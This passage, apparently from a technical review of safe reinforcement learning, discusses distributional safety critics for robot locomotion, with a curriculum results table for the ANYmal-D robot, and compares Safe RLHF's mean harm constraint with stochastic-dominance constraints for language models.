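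The remaining accidents seem to come from a lack of training data. One pretrained safety policy had no accidents in three exploration runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. All of the cart's accidents happened after the safety policy took over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the critics disagreed strongly just before the accident, which suggests the safety policy had seldom been trained in such states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose adding this disagreement, as a measure of uncertainty from limited data, to the switching rule, which so far uses only the predicted spread of outcomes.

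### Changed terrain, sensors and hardware

Most of these results come from tests in the environment where the agent trained, so they measure how well it handles the same kind of randomness. The tests used a few hundred or a thousand runs, which provide little evidence about events too rare to show up in that many. Queeney and Benosman tested altered robots, but their method uses a distribution over models instead of outcomes.

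Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, tested a critic that predicts a distribution over outcomes, under harder conditions and on real machines. The critic predicts the harm that will follow in different training conditions, and the four-legged robot then practises more often in those where the critic predicts more harm. The critic doesn't constrain the policy, and the policy's reward and learning rule stay the same.

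The safety cost rises when the robot tilts too far, folds its legs too close to its body, or hits something with a thigh or shank. The critic learns 32 quantiles of the future cost, and the curriculum ranks terrain by the average of the highest two. The curriculum also stores random events, such as pushes or changes in friction, and replays those that occurred in high-risk runs.

Ovinnikov and colleagues trained an ANYmal-D robot in simulation with six seeds. The table shows how often it fell onto its torso on terrain weighted towards the harder levels, at normal and doubled sensor noise.

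| Training curriculum | Failures, normal sensors | Failures, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard increase in difficulty | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Learning progress | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| Predictive Safety Curricula | 4.8% | 7.5% |

Prioritized Level Replay favours conditions where the policy's results differ most from its predictions, and the learning-progress curriculum favours those where the policy's reward is changing fastest. The new method did best at every terrain weighting, with and without the noise, but its lead over the learning-progress curriculum was modest. With normal sensors, the lead was 1.4 percentage points at this terrain weighting (about 1.7 standard errors across seeds) and only 0.16 points when all terrain levels were equally common.

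The hardware results are stronger. On the real ANYmal-D, shank collisions were 63% less common with the new method than with the learning-progress curriculum, and they fell for each of three matched training seeds. On a robot built for climbing stairs in explosive environments, the new method had no shank collisions in the trials.

The method has no cost budget, so a tighter budget is not a relevant control. Any prediction of harm, including its mean, might have identified the same terrain. Isolating the tail's effect requires ranking conditions by the mean of the critic's 32 quantiles instead, a version Ovinnikov and colleagues use as an ablation. The results in the table compare the method with curricula that have no safety critic, so they support practising where predicted harm is high, but not specifically where its tail is high.

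### Language models

Estimating the cost distribution is simpler for a language model that answers a single prompt. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the harm of the answer is its cost C. No later state adds harm, so one can estimate the distribution by sampling answers and scoring them, without a Bellman recursion.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from human judgements. It then maximises expected helpfulness, using a multiplier to keep expected harm within a limit. Harmful answers get positive harm scores and harmless ones get negative scores, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +5, the mean is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0.

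A 2026 method constrains the whole cost distribution instead, through stochastic dominance. In its first-order form, dominance requires that for every threshold z the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it:

P(C_new > z) ≤ P(C_reference > z)

If 2% of the reference model's answers score above 0, a model with 10% above 0 fails the dominance constraint, however harmless its other answers are. A tighter limit on the mean can't guarantee that such a model fails unless the scores have a lower bound. With a limit of −1, a model that scores −2 on 90% of answers and +5 on the rest still passes, because its mean is −1.3. But the dominance constraint is only as strict as its reference, so if the reference model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, the new model may do so too.
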